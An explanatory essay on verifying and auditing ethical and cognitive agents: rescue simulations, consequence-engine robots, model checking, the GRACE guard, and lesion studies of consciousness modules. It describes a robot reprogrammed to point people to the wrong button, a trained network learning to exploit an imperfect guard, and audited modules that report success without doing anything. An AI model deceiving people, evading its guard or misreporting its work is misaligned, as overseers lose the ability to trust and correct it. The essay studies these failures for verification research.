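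This policy did well on average, but the ship sometimes turned back after spotting the sailor. Many people think that anyone who finds a person in danger has a duty to rescue them, so the researchers tried a policy that let the ship give up before it spotted the sailor but made it complete the rescue after that. The new policy performed nearly as well on both measures.

The averages were nearly the same for a ship that abandons people in plain view and one that never does. Anyone who tests a language model by its average score could miss a similar difference. An agent can act on the duty only if its preferences depend on whether it has spotted the sailor, but nobody has to write those preferences as a rule, and a trained network could learn them. The duty prevented few returns in this simulation, but with less fuel or longer distances, completing every rescue might prevent many more.

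In another scenario, pirates attack four merchant ships at once, and the naval ship can try to protect only one. Each attack lasts up to 30 minutes and succeeds 95% of the time if nobody intervenes. Ranking the naval ship's duties does not help it choose which one to protect, because it has the same duty to all four.

The researchers compared three strategies over 1,000 cases, with the merchant ships in different positions. The naval ship could go to the closest attack, to the ship with the highest ransom, or to the attack where it could expect to save the most ransom. If it has a 20% chance of saving a ship with a $5 million ransom and an 80% chance of saving one with a $3 million ransom, the expected savings are $1 million and $2.4 million, so it should go to the ship with the lower ransom. Choosing by expected savings gave the best results in the simulation.

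That outcome is less informative than it seems, because the researchers scored the strategies by ransom saved, which the winning strategy is designed to maximise. It doesn't show that people would want a naval ship to choose this way, and the score leaves out the danger to the crews.

The researchers then gave two of the merchant ships water cannons, which can drive pirates off. Command sends a memo reporting that ships of all sizes now carry them. If the $3 million ship in the example could repel 90% of attacks by itself, protecting it would save only about $240,000, and the naval ship should go to the other ship. In the simulation, an agent that ignored the memo protected ships that could have defended themselves and left others exposed. Jones and colleagues add that an agent should consider the source of such information, since a random social media post deserves less trust than an official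 memo.

The paper also describes a scenario, without results, in which the ship detects an unidentified object adrift during a pirate attack. The ship sends a small aerial drone to mark the object with a beacon and goes after the pirates. To find this solution, the agent has to infer that a drone meant for tracking lifeboats has other uses.

Jones and colleagues use these cases to derive seven kinds of knowledge that they say agents will generally need, such as what type of conflict they face and how reliable their information is. They reviewed ten earlier approaches and found that none covered all seven. They collected no human judgements, and argue that the scenarios are simple enough for the relevance of each piece of information to be obvious. That is plausible for the water cannons, but people may disagree about how much danger a crew should accept to save one sailor.

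The requirements concern an agent's knowledge, not its code, so researchers could also test them on a language model. They could describe the four attacks to the model with no memo, with an official memo, or with the same claim in an anonymous post. If the official memo changed the model's choice and the anonymous post had much less effect, the model would meet two of the requirements in that case, however it works internally.

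### A robot that predicts harm

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a small wheeled robot designed to keep people from harm. Every half-second, software called a consequence engine simulates the next ten seconds for each of about 30 possible moves and predicts how each would affect the robot and anyone nearby.

In the main example, a person is walking towards a hole. The engine rates danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), with a slow collision rated 4.

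| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot collides with the person, who does not fall |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks a move that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the move that is least dangerous for the person. Here it moves ahead and to the right, into a collision that it would normally avoid.

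In the experiments, the hole was an area marked out in software, and a second robot played the person. The second robot could not detect the hole, but it steered around obstacles, so the first robot could save it by getting in its way. When alone, the first robot always avoided the hole. When one "person" was in danger, the first robot rescued it in every run.

The researchers then sent two "people" towards the hole at the same time. The robot saved at least one of them in about 58% of 33 runs and both in 9%. It saved neither in the remaining 14 or so runs. It sometimes tried to rescue both at once and was too late for either.

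This dithering came from the way the robot scored its moves. The working program added up attractions, one towards the robot's goal and a stronger one towards anyone in danger. Two people at equal distances attracted the robot equally, and it had no memory of having already chosen one of them. It often succeeded anyway because the robots never started at exactly the same place or moment, so the engine sometimes detected danger to one person first, and the robot set off before it detected the danger to the other.

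If a robot has time to save only one of two people and saves neither, its program has a fault, which a rule to finish any rescue it begins might fix. Any agent that reconsiders its decision many times a minute needs some way to stick to it. Language-model agents also choose again at every step, so researchers could test them for the same fault by giving them two equally urgent tasks.

### The same code used against people

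The robot's ability to predict harm can also be used to cause it. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) tested this in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* with two humanoid robots. One played a person who had to choose between two buttons on the floor without knowing which was right. The other played an assistant that knew the right button and could do nothing, walk to either button, or point to either one.

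The assistant predicted the person's choice from the direction in which the person was walking, and assumed that the person would follow if it pointed. For each of its five options, it then calculated how good the result would be for the person and for itself:

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(d - 0.25)}}$$

Here *d* is the distance, in metres, between the wrong button and the place where the person or robot would end up. The value of *q* is about 0.08 at the wrong button and almost 1 a metre away.

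A single line of code determined which of these values the assistant tried to maximise. Vanderelst and Winfield made three versions of it.

| Assistant | What it maximises | If the person heads for the right button | If the person heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The person's *q* | Does not interfere | Points to the right button |
| Competitive | Its own *q* | Goes to the right button itself | Goes to the right button itself |
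| Aggressive | Minus the person's *q* | Points to the wrong button | Does nothing |

The paper presents three runs for each version and each starting direction, which is enough to show that the change works. We would not learn much about real people from more runs, because the experiment used robots programmed to obey the pointing in place of people.

Vanderelst and Winfield argue that the problem is unavoidable, because a robot that has the information it needs to protect people from harm also has the information it needs to harm them. Their argument also applies to language models, since a model that can find a security hole in order to repair it has most of what it needs to exploit it. Vanderelst and Winfield considered making robots check their ethical rules with a secure server, but doubted that this would stop a determined designer. They concluded that prevention requires laws as well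 as engineering.

Vanderelst and Winfield's robot was easy to change because its program kept its predictions separate from its values. A trained network has no line of code that contains its values. The nearest equivalent is in the training program, where a similar change once happened by accident. In 2019, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI were training a language model to write text that people would rate highly, and a programming error reversed the sign of the reward. The model learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text, which the raters had been told to score very low. Correcting the line of code would have repaired the robot at once, but the researchers would have had to train OpenAI's model again, because training had already changed its weights.

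### Checking every possible run

Experiments with real robots test only the runs that take place. A model checker is a program that takes a simplified description of a system's possible states and the steps between them. It explores every reachable state, looking for a violation of some property. If it finds one, it outputs the steps that lead there, called a counterexample.

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the consequence engine in a form that a model checker could analyse. They replaced the laboratory floor with a grid of 25 squares that had a hole in the middle. Two people each had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at every step.

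The checker proved that the robot always reached its goal. It could not prove that nobody would fall into the hole, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a person. It did prove the weaker property that a person never fell in if the robot believed that they were in danger and that it had a safe path to them.

The researchers also calculated each person's probability of falling into the hole, which was 0% for the first and 71.9% for the second. The robot always began by moving to a far corner, the safe square closest to its goal, which put the hole between it and the second person. These probabilities are exact for the grid but very different from the results with real robots. On the grid, for example, the robot could travel any distance in a single step.

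To get a result that did not depend on the grid, Dennis and colleagues checked the consequence engine by itself. They gave it four unnamed actions, each with any combination of four bad outcomes: the person or the robot falling into the hole, or either of them colliding with something. That makes 16 possibilities for each action and 65,536 for the four together. Using the checker, they proved that the engine never chose an action that would send the person into the hole unless every other action would too.

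This proof holds in any environment, but it assumes that the engine's predictions are right. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a person will stop at the edge, the engine can follow its priorities and still let the person fall. The engine also looks only one action ahead, so it may choose a harmless action that leaves only harmful ones.

Rerunning this check would expose a reversed line of code like the one in the aggressive robot, as long as engineers check the program that the robot actually runs. It would not stop a manufacturer who leaves out the check.

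### A verified copilot

Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, applied model checking to a working Soar agent that served as copilot for a simulated air taxi, a small aircraft for short trips over a city. If the satellite position disagrees with two other sensors, as may happen among tall buildings, the agent warns the pilot, who can accept or reject the warning. One safety requirement was that the aircraft should keep using a sensor if the pilot rejects a warning that it is unreliable.

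The team first proved that the pilot and copilot would together meet the safety requirements if each behaved as specified. Software then translated the copilot's Soar rules into the language of the model checker nuXmv, which verified that the copilot met its specification. The process also exposed errors in the design and the requirements.

Nobody can verify a pilot in this way, so the proof had to assume, for example, that the pilot responds to warnings. Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, examined what happens if the pilot does not respond. A checker found a two-step counterexample in which the aircraft keeps using a sensor that the copilot has judged unreliable, although a reliable one is available.

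This example used Soar, but the gap was in the specification, which did not define what to do if no answer came. A copilot based on a trained network would also need a rule for this case. The working agent had such a rule for some cases, which let it switch sensors by itself after five seconds without a response.

This version of the copilot also used the pilot's answers to learn when to give warnings. The researchers left the learning process out of the model they verified, but they limited what the agent could learn. It always warned about the most serious errors and never about normal ones. Learning affected only the two levels in between, so a guarantee about the most serious errors did not depend on what the agent had learned. Laird's rule that rejects collisions limits a learning Soar agent in a similar way. Engineers can limit a trained network in the same way by having fixed code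 outside it handle the serious cases.

### Preparing Soar and ACT-R agents for verification

In *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* (2025), Ganeriwala, Matsumuro and colleagues try to prepare agents from both Soar and ACT-R for verification. They use the Common Model of Cognition as a shared description of the two architectures and represent an agent as a list of variables with rules for changing them.

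Their simplest agent can be hungry, thirsty, both or neither, which gives four states. If it is hungry, it eats. If it is only thirsty, it drinks. If it is neither, it stops. An agent that starts out both hungry and thirsty therefore eats, then drinks, then stops. The two properties that matter here are that the agent completes its task and that it always stops eventually. With four states, a reader can confirm both by hand.

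Another agent has to measure out two litres with a three-litre jug and a five-litre jug. It can fill the larger jug and pour from it until the smaller one is full, leaving two litres in the larger. If the jugs hold only whole litres, there are 4 × 6 = 24 combinations of amounts, some of which the agent may never reach. The ACT-R version does not evaluate the long-term results of its moves, so it may repeat the same moves endlessly unless a programmer adds planning. A model checker is well suited to finding such loops.

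The researchers translated their agents into nuXmv's language by hand but did not run the checker on them. Their work shows that the language can express the agents, but does not show that the agents have the two properties. They found translating by hand tedious and error-prone even for such small examples, and plan to automate it.

They also left out Soar's chunking and ACT-R's activation values, learned utilities and random retrieval. These omissions matter most for their third agent, which has to remember who was where. A model without activation cannot represent forgetting, so a proof that the agent always finds its answer might not hold for the agent in ACT-R. Soar's *Publications* page lists a 2026 paper on translating Soar agents for the checker PRISM, which can calculate probabilities and so should help with agents that behave randomly.

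### Translating between ACT-R and Soar

Researchers who have verified an agent in Soar may want to use it in ACT-R. In *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models*, Ganeriwala, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether ChatGPT could translate between the two. They tried versions based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on a very simple counting agent, with six attempts in each direction.

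The paper reports initial syntax errors of 67% when translating from ACT-R to Soar and 72% in the other direction. The 72% cannot be a share of six attempts, so it is unclear what the percentages measure. ChatGPT put information in the wrong parts of ACT-R's buffers, misassigned items in Soar's working memory, and wrote invalid or incomplete conditions for rules. Experts explained the mistakes and asked ChatGPT to try again. After an average of 2.5 rounds for Soar and 2.2 for ACT-R, all the translated agents ran and counted correctly.

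Both language models are now old, and current ones would probably make far fewer syntax errors. The differences between the architectures are a more lasting problem. ACT-R has no equivalent of Soar's substates, so a translator has to write extra rules that do the same work. An ACT-R rule that reads several buffers at once may become a series of operators in Soar.

Two agents can therefore count to the same number by different steps. A counting test would not show whether the translated agent still stops safely if interrupted halfway through, when it may be in a state the original never enters. Anyone relying on a proof about the original has to check the translated agent again, or prove that the two always behave alike in the relevant respects.

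### Rules around a trained network

A model checker could in principle examine a large trained network, but the number of possible inputs is enormous, and a property such as "gives no harmful advice" is hard to define in terms of words and weights. Instead, engineers can put the network inside a system of written rules and verify the rules.

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, propose a design of this kind, called GRACE, which has three parts. A moral module uses written rules to work out which types of action are acceptable. A decision-making module, which can be a language model, proposes a specific action. A guard blocks that action if it does not belong to an acceptable type. A person or committee can criticise the results and have the rules changed.

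The paper's example is a hypothetical therapy assistant that starts with two rules, to protect private information and to follow the patient's wishes. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The patient's location is private, so the moral module requires the assistant to protect it. The language model cannot call for help without revealing the location, so it does nothing. The guard approves because doing nothing discloses no private information.

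All three parts have worked as designed, but the patient is in danger. A human adviser then adds a rule that the assistant must report foreseeable harm, and gives that rule priority over privacy. A correct proof that the assistant always obeyed its original rules would not have protected the patient.

In a second message, the patient also asks the assistant not to intervene. The duty to report harm now conflicts with the patient's wishes, and no rule gives either priority. The moral module permits both calling for help and not calling, so the most important choice is now left to the language model rather than the written rules. The guard can still stop the model from calling a number that doesn't belong to an emergency service.

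If every action has to pass through the guard, a proof can establish that an agent containing a trained network never carries out an action the guard classifies as forbidden, whatever the network's weights are. The proof does not show that the network will propose anything useful or choose well among the permitted actions, since it would also hold for a guard that blocked everything.

The proof also depends on how the system turns messages and actions into symbols. Before the rules about harm can apply, some part of the system has to recognise that "I will hurt myself" expresses a foreseeable harm. Comparing a phone number with a list is easy, but judging whether a paragraph of advice is harmful requires interpretation. Jahn and colleagues expect some of the guard's checks to be probabilistic at best, and allow the guard to use neural networks to interpret what it observes. A guard that catches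 99% of forbidden actions will let through about ten of every 1,000 that the network proposes.

Even that estimate assumes that the guard's mistakes are unrelated to what the network proposes. If developers train the network with the guard in place and reward it for completing tasks, training will favour any forbidden action that helps with a task and gets past the guard. The guard then becomes an imperfect test that the network can learn to exploit, as GenProg did with its tests.

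No published trial has yet put GRACE under this kind of pressure. Simple implementations exist for a reinforcement-learning agent and for language models, and Jahn and colleagues are building a complete version. They plan to measure how reliably it enforces its rules, how much it reduces performance, and how well it uses advice from real people. A trial would be more informative if it also compared a network trained with the guard in place to one trained without it, and counted how many forbidden actions each got past the guard.

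## Removing and auditing the parts of designed agents

Because people designed GRACE's three parts, an engineer could switch off any one of them and run the agent again. Machine-learning researchers usually call removing one part of a system an ablation, and neuroscientists call damage to one part of a brain a lesion.

Brain lesions are hard to interpret because a stroke rarely damages only one region, no two patients have quite the same injury, and the brain may reorganise itself afterwards. In a designed agent, a researcher can disable one part by changing a single setting in the program. The researcher can then run the agent from the same starting point with and without that part, and attribute any difference to it.

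When researchers remove a part they wrote themselves, the result may only confirm that the part works as intended. Removing a part is more informative when it disrupts something the designer did not write the part to do, or when something the designer expected to fail keeps working.

Theories of consciousness have become a test case for this kind of experiment because they name parts that a programmer can build. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) proposed assessing AI systems in detail against the leading scientific theories. Each theory supplies indicators, or features it associates with consciousness, such as a global workspace. *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025) treats these indicators as reasons to be more or less confident that a system is conscious.

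Behaviour alone is a poor guide to whether a language model is conscious, because the model may only be repeating what people have written about their feelings. Evaluators also need to know what produces the behaviour.

### Lingering caution in ReCoN-Ipsundrum

Nicholas Humphrey suggests that sentience evolved when animals' reactions to a stimulus began to feed back into their own sensory signals, so that a sensation could outlast its cause. He calls this loop an ipsundrum. In *ReCoN-Ipsundrum*, Sanyal (2026) built a simple version of the loop into an agent that moves around a small simulated world. The agent runs on a Request Confirmation Network (ReCoN), whose units carry out scripts by exchanging requests and confirmations.

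Sanyal compared three variants, none of which learns. The baseline has no loop, and the second variant adds one. The third has the loop and a rough stand-in for emotion, a "body budget" that harmful input lowers and pleasant input raises. The agent uses this budget to calculate valence, which is high when the budget is near its target, and arousal, which rises with demands on the budget and errors in predicting it. All three variants choose a move by simulating the possibilities and scoring the results, but only the third includes valence and arousal in the score.

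In its simplest form, without the limits that keep each value between 0 and 1, the loop is

$$N_t = I_t + \pi E_{t-1} + b$$

$$X_t = dX_{t-1} + (1-d)N_t, \qquad E_t = ghX_t$$

Here *I* is the current stimulus, *N* is the sensory signal, *X* is a running average of that signal, and *E* is the feedback that enters the next step. The constant *b* is 0.5, *d* sets how much of the average carries over, and *π*, *g* and *h* set the strength of the feedback. Together, the equations give the share of a stimulus's effect on *X* that survives each step:

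$$\alpha = d + (1-d)gh\pi$$

If *d* is 0.8 and *ghπ* is 0.5, values chosen here for illustration, then *α* is 0.9, and about 35% of the effect remains after ten steps. Without feedback, *α* would be 0.8 and about 11% would remain. Sanyal's lesion sets both *d* and *π* to zero, which makes *α* zero.

In one test, Sanyal made the agent touch a hazard once, then removed the hazard and held the agent in a safe place while recording its planned moves for 200 steps. Sanyal counted a plan to turn instead of moving forward as caution. Over 20 random seeds, caution lasted about 90 steps in the variant with emotion (confidence interval 52 to 128) and 5 steps in the other two. Sanyal measured caution in windows of five steps, so 5 steps probably means that those variants showed none.

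In another test, Sanyal disabled the loop three steps into a run and added up the sensory signal over the next 150 steps. The lesion reduced the total by 20.3% in the variant with only the loop and by 27.9% in the variant that also had emotion. The total did not change in the baseline, which had no loop.

Sanyal acknowledges the objection that this is circular. The loop makes the signal persist, so removing it is bound to reduce persistence, as the formula for *α* already implies. Sanyal therefore treats the lesion mainly as a check that the program works as intended.

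Much of the 20.3% reduction may reflect a lower resting level instead of a shorter memory of the stimulus. The loop feeds back part of the constant 0.5, which raises the signal even when nothing has happened to the agent. In the variant with only the loop, the lesion reduced the total by about 19, to about 75, which is what a steady signal of 0.5 would add up to over 150 steps. In the hazard test, the signal above its resting level came to only about 0.24.

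For Sanyal, the more important finding is that the loop alone kept the signal going after the hazard had gone but did not make the agent cautious. The agent became cautious only when the emotional variables also influenced its choice of moves. The variant with emotion also stopped to look around about 31 times during 200 steps of free exploration, compared with about once for the variants without it.

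The dissociation result is less circular than the lesion result, but much of it also follows from Sanyal's design. The scoring formula penalises forward moves when arousal is high, so an agent whose arousal lingers tends to plan turns. A reader of the code could have predicted the caution, but probably not that it would last 90 steps instead of 20 or 200.

Sanyal concludes that such signs are easy to engineer. A short feedback loop and a few scoring terms are enough to make an agent act cautiously for 90 steps after a harmful contact, which someone who saw only the behaviour might take as evidence of pain. Sanyal does not claim that any of the agents is conscious, and recommends that evaluators inspect the mechanism and test it with lesions as well as observing behaviour.

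### Confidence and memory in partly trained agents

*Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (Phua, 2025) trained small neural networks to move around a grid by imitating a program that always gave the correct action. The designer chose the networks' parts and connections, but training set the weights, so these agents are more like ordinary trained networks than Sanyal's are. The main comparisons used 20 training runs per condition.

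The first experiment concerned higher-order theories, according to which a state is conscious only if the system represents itself as being in that state. Phua gave the agent a workspace with four memory slots and a self-model that summarised the workspace, the agent's other memory and its intended action. The agent saw a faint cue, decided which of two types it was, and on half the trials also gave its confidence.

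Phua then replaced the self-model's output with zeros. Accuracy barely changed, from 88.5% to 88.2%, but the agent's confidence no longer predicted whether it was right. Phua measured this by the probability that the agent is more confident on a random correct trial than on a random incorrect one. That probability fell from 0.92 to 0.50, the level expected from guessing. Phua compares this to blindsight, in which people with brain damage can respond to things they are not aware of seeing.

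The wiring largely guaranteed this result. The part of the network that produced the confidence figure received input only from the self-model, so when that input was all zeros, it gave nearly the same figure every time, about 0.54. The part that chose the answer read the workspace directly, so the lesion could not affect it. Phua had also trained the confidence figure to predict whether the agent's answer would be correct. The experiment shows that the self-model learned something useful, but not that a network needs a self-model to judge its own accuracy.

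In another lesion, Phua removed the workspace but left on the self-model that monitored it. The agent's confidence became uninformative, with a score of 0.49. This outcome was less obvious, since the agent no longer had any evidence against its answers and could have become overconfident instead.

The second experiment tested global workspace theory. The agent had to remember two cues while moving around an empty room, and then report both. It got both right in 99.5% of episodes with four workspace slots, 28.1% with two, and 0% with none. Phua had routed the cues only through the workspace, so the agent was bound to fail without one.

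The result with two slots is more interesting because two slots would seem to be enough for two cues. Phua found that later input displaced a cue sooner when there were fewer slots. In a smaller test with five training runs, Phua also tried to decode the stimulus from the agent's internal state. This worked about equally well at every capacity above zero and failed at zero. Losing slots therefore had a gradual effect on behaviour but an all-or-nothing effect on decoding, so either measure alone would have given a misleading picture of the workspace.

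In the third experiment, Phua added random noise to the workspace. An agent with a workspace but no self-model fell to 75% accuracy when the noise was about 4% of the size of the signal. An agent with both parts stayed above 80% at 50% noise.

When Phua switched off the self-model and let the agent choose actions directly from the workspace, the agent was still robust. Its robustness must come from something else about how Phua built or trained that type of agent. This was the most informative of Phua's lesions because it ruled out the explanation the design suggested, which was that the self-model filters out noise.

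Phua also adapted a measure used on people, in which researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and measure the complexity of its response. The response is more complex in conscious people than in people under anaesthesia or in deep sleep. Phua injected noise into the agents instead and measured the complexity of their activity. If the measure worked in the same way, the agent with a workspace should have scored higher than two simpler agents because its parts are more closely connected, but it scored 0.33 and they scored 0.84 and 0.78.

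Phua suggests that a shared workspace makes activity more repetitive, and that simple agents that fail at the task can produce disorder that the measure counts as complexity. This result does not refute the measure for human brains, but it does mean that researchers should check what the measure responds to in an artificial agent before applying it.

### Whether a workspace is doing any work

Even when a lesion ruins performance, it may not reveal what the missing part did. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a network that has to locate a football. One module stores who holds each object, and another stores where each person is. The first module might send the name of the person holding the football, and the second would then look up that person's location. But if the first module can also access the location records, it might work out the football's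 location itself and send that, so that the second module only repeats it. Cutting the connection would make the network fail in both cases.

He and Wu distinguish these cases by transplanting a message from one run to another. In one input, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In another, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. They run the network on the first input but replace the first module's message with the one it produced for the second input.

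If the receiving module doesn't use the message, the network will still output "room". If the message contains a finished answer, the network will output "kitchen". If the message contains Bill's name and the receiving module looks it up in its own records, the network will output "hospital". On small networks built to work in a known way, the test identified the right process every time.

He and Wu then applied the test to small language models with a built-in workspace. In their main models, 97.2% of transplants produced the answer expected from a lookup, compared with 0.4% of runs without a transplant. Two other models differed from each other only in their training data. One had learned to repeat finished answers and the other to look them up. Removing the workspace could not have revealed this difference, because both models answered almost every question correctly with it and failed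 without it.

In another design, one module could read all the records, and after training it hardly used the workspace the designers had built. When He and Wu blocked everything the modules received from the workspace, the models still answered 2,017 of 2,048 questions correctly.

Lesions can also make a part look less important than it is. He and Wu gave two models a second route for messages, so that either route could support good performance. Removing the workspace reduced their correct answers by only 22 and 6 out of 512. But transplanting a message through the workspace changed 76 and 134 answers to the one expected from a lookup, which shows that both models were using the workspace even though they performed nearly as well without it.

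### An audit of 25 named modules

Researchers can also check a designed part by reading its code, which is especially useful when its name suggests an impressive ability. *Real Computation or Merely Naming?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited an agent system built around a language model. The system's documentation described 25 modules with names such as "global workspace", "theory of mind" and "causal reasoning".

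The audit asked four questions about each module:

1. What does the module compute?
2. Is this a real algorithm, a table of fixed rules, a simple heuristic with a grander name, an unfinished stub, or only a name?
3. Does the computed value reach any output?
4. Does the module have side effects?

For the third question, a value counted only if it could change what the system did or returned, so log entries and decorative text did not count.

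None of the 25 modules' own calculations influenced what the system did next. In 18 modules, the computed value never reached an output. Four others added only decorative text or labels that had no effect. Two did some real work, but the system discarded the results or reported success without doing anything. The last did call the language model, but it did not use seven results it had calculated beforehand.

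| Module | What the code did |
|---|---|
| Theory of mind | Returned 0.7, reduced by 10% for each level of reasoning about another mind |
| Self-awareness | Counted keywords to detect false statements and chose its level of uncertainty at random |
| Causal reasoning | Judged which of two things caused the other from the sign of their correlation, and was right half the time |
| Global workspace | Gave the same "consciousness score" to 200 different sets of contents |
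| Hemisphere coordination | Produced "associations" by spelling words backwards |

Some of these modules would pass an ordinary software test, because the system calls them and they run without errors. A lesion would immediately expose many of them, because removing a module whose results are never used changes nothing. But one useless module, the "holographic memory", reset the random number generator for the whole program, which altered the behaviour of every other module that used random numbers.

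Chen and colleagues followed the audit with 12 experiments, 11 on modules from this system and one on a second system. They set 61 criteria in advance. The results confirmed 53, contradicted five, partly settled two and were ambiguous on one. Chen and colleagues point out that most of the criteria predicted failures already visible in the code. The 53 confirmations are therefore mainly evidence that they had read the code correctly.

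Chen and colleagues also repaired some modules to check that the audit could distinguish a broken mechanism from a missing one. The planning module contained a real search algorithm, but it could not solve the example in its own documentation and solved only one of 36 test tasks, a success rate of 0.028. After they fixed four faults, the rate rose to 0.639. They had predicted that these four repairs would be enough to solve every task, but they needed a fifth to reach 1.000.

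The causal reasoning module could not be repaired in a similar way, because it contained no method for working out the effects of an intervention. Somebody would have to write one. For a developer, this difference matters more than the fact that both modules failed the audit.

The second system was supposed to calculate integrated information, a measure of how much the parts of a system depend on each other. The mathematics was sound, and so was a built-in check that compared the result with chance. But the running system never used the check because a lookup table lacked an entry. As a result, it gave pure noise scores of 0.42 to 0.46 and classified it as integrated. When Chen and colleagues ran the check separately, it correctly found no integration in the noise.

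Language-model agents carried out the initial audit, and nobody measured how consistently they judged the modules. But the agents cited line numbers that other researchers can check, and none of the 11 experiments on the main system contradicted their verdicts. The verdicts on the other 14 modules rest on reading the code alone. Chen and colleagues examined only one system in full and did not choose it at random, so their results cannot show how common empty modules are.

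McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticised programs that seemed to understand a concept because a programmer had given a symbol a suggestive English name. The essay *Truly Part of You* quotes McDermott's test, which is to replace the name with something like "G1073" and see whether the program is still impressive. If a module that returns 0.7, less 10% per level, were called G1073, nobody would think it understands other minds.

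The same applies to safety features. If a developer says an agent has an ethics module or a guard, an evaluator can change the module's verdict and see whether the agent's actions change. If they don't, the module provides no protection.

### Cognitive models as templates for language agents

Borrowing from cognitive science can still be useful even if some modules turn out to be empty. In *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents*, Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should borrow more. They point out that developers can combine several language models into one agent in far too many ways to try them all. Cognitive scientists have already worked out how to divide many tasks into steps, and AI researchers have done the same for problems such as search.

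Liu and colleagues define a template as a set of modules, each of which is a language model or a software tool, together with the connections between them. A module runs only after it receives the outputs of the modules before it. One of their examples is the Modular Agentic Planner, which has six modules based on functions that neuroscientists attribute to the prefrontal cortex. One module breaks a task into parts, another proposes actions, another looks for errors and another predicts what will happen. The planner did well on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi.

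Another agent helps people decide what to say. It follows a theory in which speakers choose their words by imagining how listeners will react. The agent drafts several messages, simulates how different audiences would respond, and recommends the best. Human judges preferred its suggestions to those of simpler versions, including some with parts removed.

These agents avoid the most common fault in the audited system because a template specifies where each module's output goes, though a developer still has to implement those connections correctly. Liu and colleagues also argue that templates make agents easier to interpret. Templates do this for the messages between modules, which a person can read, but much less for the processing inside each module, which a language model carries out.

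A module can improve an agent's performance without doing what its name suggests. An error-checking module, for example, might help simply because it gives the language model another attempt at the problem. Developers could test this by replacing the module with an extra attempt of the same length, without the instruction to look for errors. If the agent did equally well, the error-checking label would be misleading.

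Liu and colleagues present mostly successful examples and don't systematically compare these templates with other designs. They also acknowledge that newer reasoning models can often break down a task without a separate module. This fits Sutton's argument that general methods eventually overtake hand-built structure. If a single network does this work, auditors lose the readable messages between modules, which are the easiest way to audit the agent.

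### Networks in which nobody placed the parts

Lesions are harder to use on an ordinary trained network because a researcher first has to decide what counts as a part. In Phua's agents, the self-model was a separate component that the experimenter could replace with zeros. In a language model, the same function might involve units that are spread across many layers and also do other things. If a lesion has no effect, the function may be absent, the researcher may have removed the wrong units, or another part of the network may have taken over.

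The last possibility is a particular concern for transformers. Anthropic has removed much of a workspace-like structure that its researchers found in Claude, and *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) warns that transformers can "self-repair" after such operations. The two-route models of He and Wu show how this could mislead a researcher, even though people designed both message routes. Lesions can also suggest misleading functions for the parts of a microprocessor, even though its design is known.

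The first half of Chen and colleagues' method also has no direct equivalent for a trained network. Their auditors could follow a value through the code to see whether the system used it, but nobody can read a network's weights that way. Interpretability researchers often name patterns they find inside networks, and these names need testing as much as the names of designed modules do. For example, a pattern that appears when a model writes about deception may have no influence on whether the model deceives anyone.

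Experiments that change a part and observe the result are easier to transfer to trained networks. He and Wu tried their transplant test on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small transformer language model that was not designed around a workspace. The model first produced a name and later had to find that name in a table of codes. When they transplanted the model's internal representation of a different name, the number of answers expected from a lookup rose from 12 to 71 out of 128.

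The effect was weaker than in the models designed for the test, but it shows that the method doesn't require a built-in workspace. He and Wu still had to know where to intervene. They could find the name's representation because they had chosen a task in which the model wrote the name down. They wouldn't have that starting point for a goal or plan that the model never put into words.

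## Testing interpretability tools on systems whose workings are known

Researchers can use tools to search for the parts of a network that produce a behaviour. These tools nearly always return something, but nobody knows the right answer for an ordinary trained network. Researchers therefore also run the tools on systems they already understand and check the results against the design.

### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

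In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the methods of neuroscience on a processor whose workings were already known, the MOS 6502 used in the Apple I and Commodore 64. An earlier team had dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the chip under a microscope, and traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors. The resulting simulation tracked every transistor and wire accurately enough to run old video games.

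Jonas and Kording treated the chip as a brain and three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games, so they recorded ten simulated seconds of each one starting up. To lesion the chip, they forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game.

| Effect of the lesion | Number of transistors |
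|---|---|
| No game failed | 1,565 |
| One game failed | 186 |
| Two games failed | 200 |
| All three games failed | 1,560 |

The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors on the chip, which makes no difference to the argument.

The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries out a simple operation such as adding two numbers, and moves on to the next. Its transistors make up adders, storage registers and other general-purpose circuits, and no part of the chip is specialised for any game. A neuroscientist who knew nothing about computers might still conclude that some of the 186 transistors were "Donkey Kong transistors".

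Suppose Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that subtracts while starting up. Lesioning a transistor in the subtraction circuit would then stop Donkey Kong and leave the other two running. It would also stop any fourth game that used subtraction. The result would correctly show that Donkey Kong needs the transistor, but three games are too few to show that only Donkey Kong needs it. Jonas and Kording point out that they would have learned more from lesions if they could have controlled which instructions the chip was running.

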